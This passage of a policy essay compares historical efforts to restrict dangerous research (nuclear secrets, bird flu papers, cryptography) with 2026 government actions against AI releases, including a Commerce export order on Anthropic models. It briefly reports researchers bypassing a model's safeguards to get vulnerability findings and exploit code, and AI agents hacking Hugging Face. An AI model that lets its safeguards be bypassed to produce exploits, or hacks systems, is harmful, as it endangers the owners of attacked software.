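The letter's effect is less certain. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian describes several other sources of information. Before the German invasion, two Soviet physicists used a paper by Rudolf Peierls to help calculate that a bomb would need only kilograms of the right uranium. Peierls had wondered whether to publish the paper, but did so openly in Britain. In October 1941, a spy in London sent Moscow a British report on how to build a bomb, but the head of the secret police suspected a trap and did nothing. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after a report of German work on a bomb. Censorship at American journals did not stop the spies, and it came too late to keep Peierls's paper from Soviet readers.

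A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet project more than a lack of physics knowledge did. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which by one account saved them a year on their first reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about 200,000 of them mining in Eastern Europe. The general in charge of the American project claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But the Soviet Union found the uranium it needed once it searched in earnest, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

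### The Atomic Energy Act and *The Progressive*

Four months after Tolman told Tate that editors had no legal duty to consult anyone, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their nuclear fuel or using that fuel for power, unless a new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. No official had to classify the information first, so lawyers came to call it "born secret". The government read the Act as applying to journalists, company engineers and professors, even if they had worked the information out themselves. A person who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also gave the government ownership of nearly all the country's nuclear fuel.

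Even so, the Act did not apply outside the United States. British scientists who had worked on the American bomb went home with what they remembered, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had worked this out in outline from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print his article, but in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade it. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. But he reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would take away some of its freedom for a time, while wrongly allowing publication could help bring about a nuclear war.

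The injunction lasted six months and applied only to the magazine. Meanwhile, other people searched for the same information to prove it was already public, and one of them found a government report containing much of it on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, gave a similar account in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November.

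The law failed to keep the article secret, which is how the case is usually remembered, but there is no evidence that the article helped anybody build a hydrogen bomb. A builder would also need a working fission bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb and factories to make everything else, and these are much harder to get than the idea.

### Bird flu and conditions on grants

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo sent theirs to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, referred both papers to a biosecurity advisory board.

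The board had no power over the journals. In December 2011 it recommended that they publish the findings without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments, and that the government share those details with people who needed them. The editors were willing to wait if the government set up a system for sharing them. The Partnership on AI later recommended almost the same arrangement for risky AI papers. The board's plan failed over the question of who would qualify to receive the details. A meeting of experts at the World Health Organization in February 2012 found no workable answer and favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and recommended publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he obtained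 a Dutch export licence. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

The restriction on papers therefore applied to two journals, which agreed to it, for about half a year. A restriction on experiments lasted longer. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause went on for a year. Few laboratories could do such experiments, and the people who ran those laboratories knew each other.

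After that, the US government relied on its control of research funding. In October 2014 it stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way, and asked researchers with private money to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals case by case. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy on risky biological research that would take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also halted federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

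All these measures are weak because they are conditions on grants. In 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus that combined the Omicron variant's spike with an older strain. Officials at the National Institutes of Health complained that nobody had cleared the work with them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not have to ask. Its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, so the experiments had oversight, but not from federal officials.

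Some federal rules apply regardless of who funds the research. Since 2002, anyone in the United States who keeps any pathogen from a federal list of especially dangerous ones has had to register and pass security checks. The list includes the most dangerous bird flu strains. But a list of organisms is poorly suited to controlling experiments that make an unlisted organism more dangerous.

Trump's order acknowledged the gap by giving officials 180 days to produce a strategy for risky research without federal funding, including wider screening of orders placed with companies that make DNA. It also told them to propose legislation wherever their powers fell short. Progress was slow at first, and the September 2025 deadline for replacing the 2024 policy passed without a replacement. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would set up an independent board with the power to block dangerous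 projects, but only those with federal money, so it would leave the same gap. At the federal level, only a new act of Congress could cover a private laboratory that takes no grants and avoids the listed organisms. The equivalent gap in AI is much larger, because companies pay for nearly all of the strongest models.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Cryptography research needs very little, unlike flu research, which needs live virus and a secure laboratory. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had most of the American expertise in cryptography. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. In 1977 three researchers at MIT found a practical version, known as RSA.

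That July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society that published much of this work, warning that papers and talks on cryptography might break arms export rules. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Because of the letter, the MIT researchers delayed mailing their report, which thousands of *Scientific American* readers had requested, while lawyers looked into it. Hellman went ahead with talks at a conference in October, but on legal advice he gave them himself instead of letting his students do it. The RSA paper appeared in a journal early in 1978. Around the same time, the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew the order within months after protests.

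The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, an American Council on Education study group that included the NSA recommended that researchers send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Many researchers did send their papers, and the NSA objected to few of them. The scheme's main benefit was better relations between the two sides, and it is hard to find an important result that it kept from the public.

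One determined person could still release a result that others had decided to withhold. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, who by then worked at the photocopier company Xerox, and Xerox decided not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

Governments had more success with results that had never left their own offices. In 1973, Clifford Cocks devised essentially the same method as RSA at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT researchers found it independently after four years. IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published the technique about sixteen years later, in 1990. Nobody inside could have known in advance how long either result would stay exclusive.

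### December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about another such secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

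In 1977 the NSA dealt with academics who had already written their papers. This time the companies told the government before any paper existed, and no journal or conference was involved. Anthropic had published other results on encryption that week, which are unrelated according to the joint statement. The company published what it thought was safe and held back the rest without having to ask a reviewer.

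Only press reports describe what the government asked for in return. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP, which reported that the companies appeared to be continuing their tests (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*). The companies' statement endorsed Goldwasser's argument against slowing such research.

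*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also told officials about unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The talks had been going on since the summer, and it was unclear whether every company had paused. The article also reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It names no source for this and no law under which it happened.

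The secret lasted for months before the authorities deliberately revealed part of it, because nobody replaces their encryption without a reason. On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call, while a separate government statement the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of the internet's traffic, wrote that he had been briefed but could not give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The technical director of Britain's cybersecurity agency said the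 discovery was "new" and "valid", according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

Flyorov had to infer a secret programme from missing articles. In December 2026, a hostile government could read in the newspapers that AI models had found real weaknesses in encryption, and could use its own models to look for them. The warning was probably still right, since defenders need a long time to change their systems, but it started a race between defenders and attackers.

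Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. If the first discoveries date from about August, and open-weight models trail the best released ones by four to ten months, comparable tools might be public between December 2026 and June 2027. This is a crude estimate, because the discoveries came from unreleased models and skill at general tests may not carry over to this kind of mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of taking several more years. On these figures, they would finish just in time, but most other organisations would be late.

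### Which conditions made restriction hold

| Case | Who could do the work | Physical bottleneck | Whom the law reached | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups | Little, for the experiment | Nobody | A few weeks |
| Fission, 1940–46 | Physicists in several countries | Uranium and huge factories | Mainly staff on government projects | Five years in the journals, less against spies |
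| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Patient amateurs, for the outline | None for the article, severe for the bomb | Everyone in the United States | Six months for the article |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Few laboratories | Live virus and secure laboratories | Nobody, apart from a Dutch licence | About six months |
| Academic cryptography, 1977–81 | Any good mathematician | None | Unclear, and rarely enforced | Months at most |
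| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | A few companies, for now | Computing power | No known legal order | Some months so far |

Having few people to persuade helps, but it isn't enough. In 1939 only two groups had to agree, and the scheme ended when one refused. The 1940 agreement worked because Hitler's army had just made the danger obvious to people who had laughed at it a year before. AI researchers don't have that kind of agreement about the danger of AI.

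Physical bottlenecks did the most to limit what anyone could do with a leaked result, but they tend to loosen, as the Soviet search for uranium showed. Laws can restrain people who would otherwise publish. The Atomic Energy Act kept a magazine from publishing an article for six months, which no agreement among editors could have done. It was much less useful against hobbyists working from library sources.

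Training the strongest AI models meets these conditions fairly well, because only a few large companies have the chips for it. A law requiring a licence for the largest training runs would be about as likely to work as the early controls on uranium, which gained the United States a few years.

The resemblance ends once a model is trained. Nobody could copy a uranium plant, but a leaked model can be copied and run on far less hardware than it took to train. Shevlane observes that AI researchers build the things they study, and that the best description of a model is the model itself. Sharing a finding can therefore mean handing over a working model, whereas readers of papers in the other fields still had to build something.

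Many AI results, such as a way around a safety filter, don't need a large training run, and restricting them is about as hard as restricting cryptography was in 1977. The encryption weaknesses are an intermediate case. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, so for now an attacker may need expensive machines as well as the idea.

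Academic journals had real control in only one of these cases, and that control depended on the absence of preprint archives. In 1940, a physicist whose paper Tate turned down had few other ways to reach foreign readers.

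## Government powers to stop a company releasing or publishing results

Journals no longer have the control that Tate had in 1940, so a government that wants to keep an AI result from spreading needs power over the people who have it. US officials have several such powers, but people can avoid each one. Export controls generally stop applying to information once somebody publishes it, the law on secret inventions affects only people who apply for patents, and contract terms bind only those who sign.

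### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. "Technology" means information that people need to develop, make or use a controlled item, whether or not it is written down. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the detailed rules, bind universities and individuals as well as companies, and a deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison. The rules also apply inside the United States. If a laboratory in California gives controlled technology to a foreign employee who is not a permanent resident, this counts as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country.

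Commerce usually triggers the licence requirement by putting an item on a public list, but it can also write privately to one company and immediately require a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

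Two exclusions in the EAR protect most academic work. § 734.7 excludes information already made public without restriction. § 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, even before publication. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published, as long as the researchers intend to publish them and have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national security reasons.

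Suppose the Commerce Department expanded its export control list to include methods for training models to attack software, and a university group with a Chinese doctoral student was working on such a method.

1. The student can see everything during the project, because the group intends to publish.
2. The group can send its manuscript to conference organisers in any country, because the rules treat a submission for open publication as published.
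3. Once the group posts a preprint, the method is outside the controls, and anyone can send it anywhere.

A conference might persuade the group to leave out the crucial steps and share them only with vetted defenders, as the Partnership on AI recommended. The group would then no longer intend to publish those steps, so giving them to a defender in another country could require a licence. Authors who withhold details therefore have less legal freedom than those who release everything, and have to consult a lawyer.

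Commerce can narrow the exclusion for published information. It still controls some encryption software and certain files for making gun parts even when they are public. When the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to the control list in January 2025, it left out open weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, so at the start of 2026 no item on the list specifically covered AI models.

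### Secret patents and government contracts

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers anyone who applies for a US patent, even if the government paid for none of the work. If a defence agency concludes that disclosing the invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the applicant to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can keep renewing it. Breaking an order can bring two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force at any time. Davida received one in the 1970s.

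An order also stops the applicant from writing a paper about the invention, so in principle the Act could cover an AI training method. But it doesn't affect anyone who never files for a patent. A company can keep the method as a trade secret instead, and if academics post a preprint before filing, officials have little left to protect.

A government that pays for research can attach conditions to the money, as the US government did with bird flu research. US defence contractors usually need written approval to release even unclassified information about their contract work, unless the work is fundamental research. A 1985 presidential directive tells agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted unless they classify it. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they can't classify a method that a company developed with its own money, unless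 it is a nuclear secret covered by the Atomic Energy Act.

People who accept access to classified information face the strictest limits on what they can publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, to submit his writing for review, even though the government did not claim that his book contained any secrets. AI researchers may increasingly face such agreements, because the government now uses classified benchmarks to test models for hacking skill, and a company employee who worked on those benchmarks would presumably have to sign one.

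Officials can also refuse to buy from a company. In February 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such a designation reduces a company's sales but doesn't prevent it from releasing a model.

### Papers, code and weights as speech

The First Amendment limits how officials can use these powers. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. The 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* is the best-known exception, and the government dropped that case before an appeals court ruled.

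In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued. In 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographers' source code, the human-readable form of a program. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place.

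Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid, and told the lower court to consider what the code does when it runs. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. It relied on the same distinction, accepting that the program was speech but allowing the government to restrict what it did.

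| What a company wants to make available | Export rules once it is public | Protection as speech | What no court has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper describing a method | Outside control | Strong | How much danger would justify an order to stop it |
| Source code | Outside control, with a few exceptions | Yes, but judges also weigh what the code does | Whether a licence for publishing code can be valid |
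| Model weights | Probably outside control | Unclear | Whether weights are speech |
| Use of a model over the internet | Unclear, since customers never receive the model | Unclear | Whether providing access is an export |

The argument that persuaded the judges in Junger's case works poorly for model weights, because nobody can read billions of parameters to learn an idea. But researchers share weights so that others can study a model, and a model's answers look a lot like speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if the Supreme Court protected weights as speech, the DVD case suggests that the government could still restrict a model for what it does.

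### The order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department first used its export powers on an AI model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They were the same model, but Fable was public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while only selected partners could use Mythos. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

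On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody within hours.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited the section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these legal grounds against all foreigners.

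Letting someone use a model over the internet is also probably not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt, receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had it.

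Commerce could reply that selling access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because customers can distil the model from its answers. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code.

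The government might have a better argument about particular answers from a model. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the EAR might cover an answer containing information necessary for a cyberattack tool. But this would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters failed to block such answers.

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for published material, since so many people had access to Fable. This argument seems weak, because the public could use Fable but could not obtain a copy. The exclusion would fit much better if Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to download. Under the present rules, a company might therefore gain legal freedom by posting its weights, a release it can never undo.

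On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

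Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June. It claimed that the directive exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Challengers have to make this kind of claim because Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action. The case may never produce a ruling, since Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

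### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory controls on releases but left Commerce's export powers unchanged. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, describes a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking skill. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. That clause does not affect Commerce's export powers because it limits only Section 3.

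OpenAI was the next company to hold back a model. In late June, two White House offices asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

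No public account of the request mentions a statute. But the request came less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI had a good idea of what might follow a refusal. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration approved a wide release after CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran further tests. OpenAI set the launch for 9 July.

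The White House finished designing the voluntary review by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The review appears to leave out open-weight models, according to people familiar with the process cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Officials reportedly want to review each model in a form as close to launch as possible.

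A 30-day review at that point would be a serious delay, because the median gap between a leading laboratory's releases was 49 days in early 2026, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026).

### CAISI stops publishing

Officials face the fewest legal obstacles when they restrict what their own agencies publish. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI had no publication exclusion to rely on, and the First Amendment gives a government agency no right to publish against its superiors' wishes.

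In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, noting that its reports had shown developers and businesses the security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre, since renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its regular assessments in November and had no permanent director (HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*). Its partners could still publish during the pause, and in October the company Scale AI released a test, developed with the centre, of how models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

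The actions against Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to products but did not stop anyone from writing a paper. The instruction to CAISI stopped people who were testing models for danger from publishing their research.

### Powers in Europe and China

The AI Act sets out a procedure for the European Commission to do what Lutnick did by letter. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it refuses. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The EU's separate rules on technology exports exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but national authorities can read these exemptions narrowly, as the Dutch did when they required an export licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper.

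Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research and internal use if the company doesn't offer the service to the public in mainland China. In 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms like the app's to its list of technologies that need an export licence. The government has still allowed Chinese companies to release many strong open-weight models, which makes it harder to control where those models go.

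### Speed and discretion

The best argument for the American powers is speed, since few people would want to wait for a new law if a model really let amateurs shut down power grids. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, while Congress is still revising the FRONTIER Act. A single letter also removed a model that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people, which no conference could do.

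In this case, though, the danger may have been small. Anthropic tested other models on the reported vulnerabilities, and several weaker ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could also write the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon, according to Rozenshtein. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the government cut off one source of a capability that people could still get from several other models.

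Outsiders couldn't easily judge this, because Commerce did not publish the letter or explain the threat. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had already fallen out with the company and publicly celebrated the order, which encouraged suspicions that it was a punishment. The Ninth Circuit judges in Bernstein's case had objected that encryption licensing similarly gave officials wide discretion and offered no prompt way to challenge their decisions.

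In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to provide clear standards and a defined process. Such rules seem better than leaving the power with an official who doesn't have to give reasons, even if they make emergency orders somewhat slower.

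The order also hurt defenders, while attackers using other models were unaffected. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many companies were using it to find vulnerabilities. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to Lutnick that he had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A legal expert quoted in the same article expected companies to become less willing to cooperate with government testing if officials respond to disputed findings this harshly. That would undermine the voluntary review, which depends on their cooperation.

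The American government also can't use export law to recall a model that a Chinese company has already posted online. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can trace. This is largely right for weights, code and written methods, which anybody can copy, but it goes too far for models that run on their owner's servers, since Anthropic switched off two such models in an evening.

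### The model that nobody releases

These powers are weakest against the company in the earlier example, which trains a model on its secret software exercises and gives the model only to its own engineers. It files no patent and has no government contract, so the Invention Secrecy Act and procurement rules don't affect it. The voluntary review is for models that a developer plans to release and chooses to submit. According to Nolan, the company's own staff would have limited access to a model during the review, for at most 30 days.

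Export controls could restrict internal use of a model if Commerce sent the company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Foreign engineers without permanent residence would have to stop using the model, but their American colleagues could continue. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce would also have to know that the model existed. Unreleased models have already posed a danger, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face were running partly on one of OpenAI's.

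Export controls also do not stop a result from spreading inside the United States. An American engineer who leaves the company and explains the exercises to a domestic rival has not exported anything, unless a foreign national without permanent residence is present.
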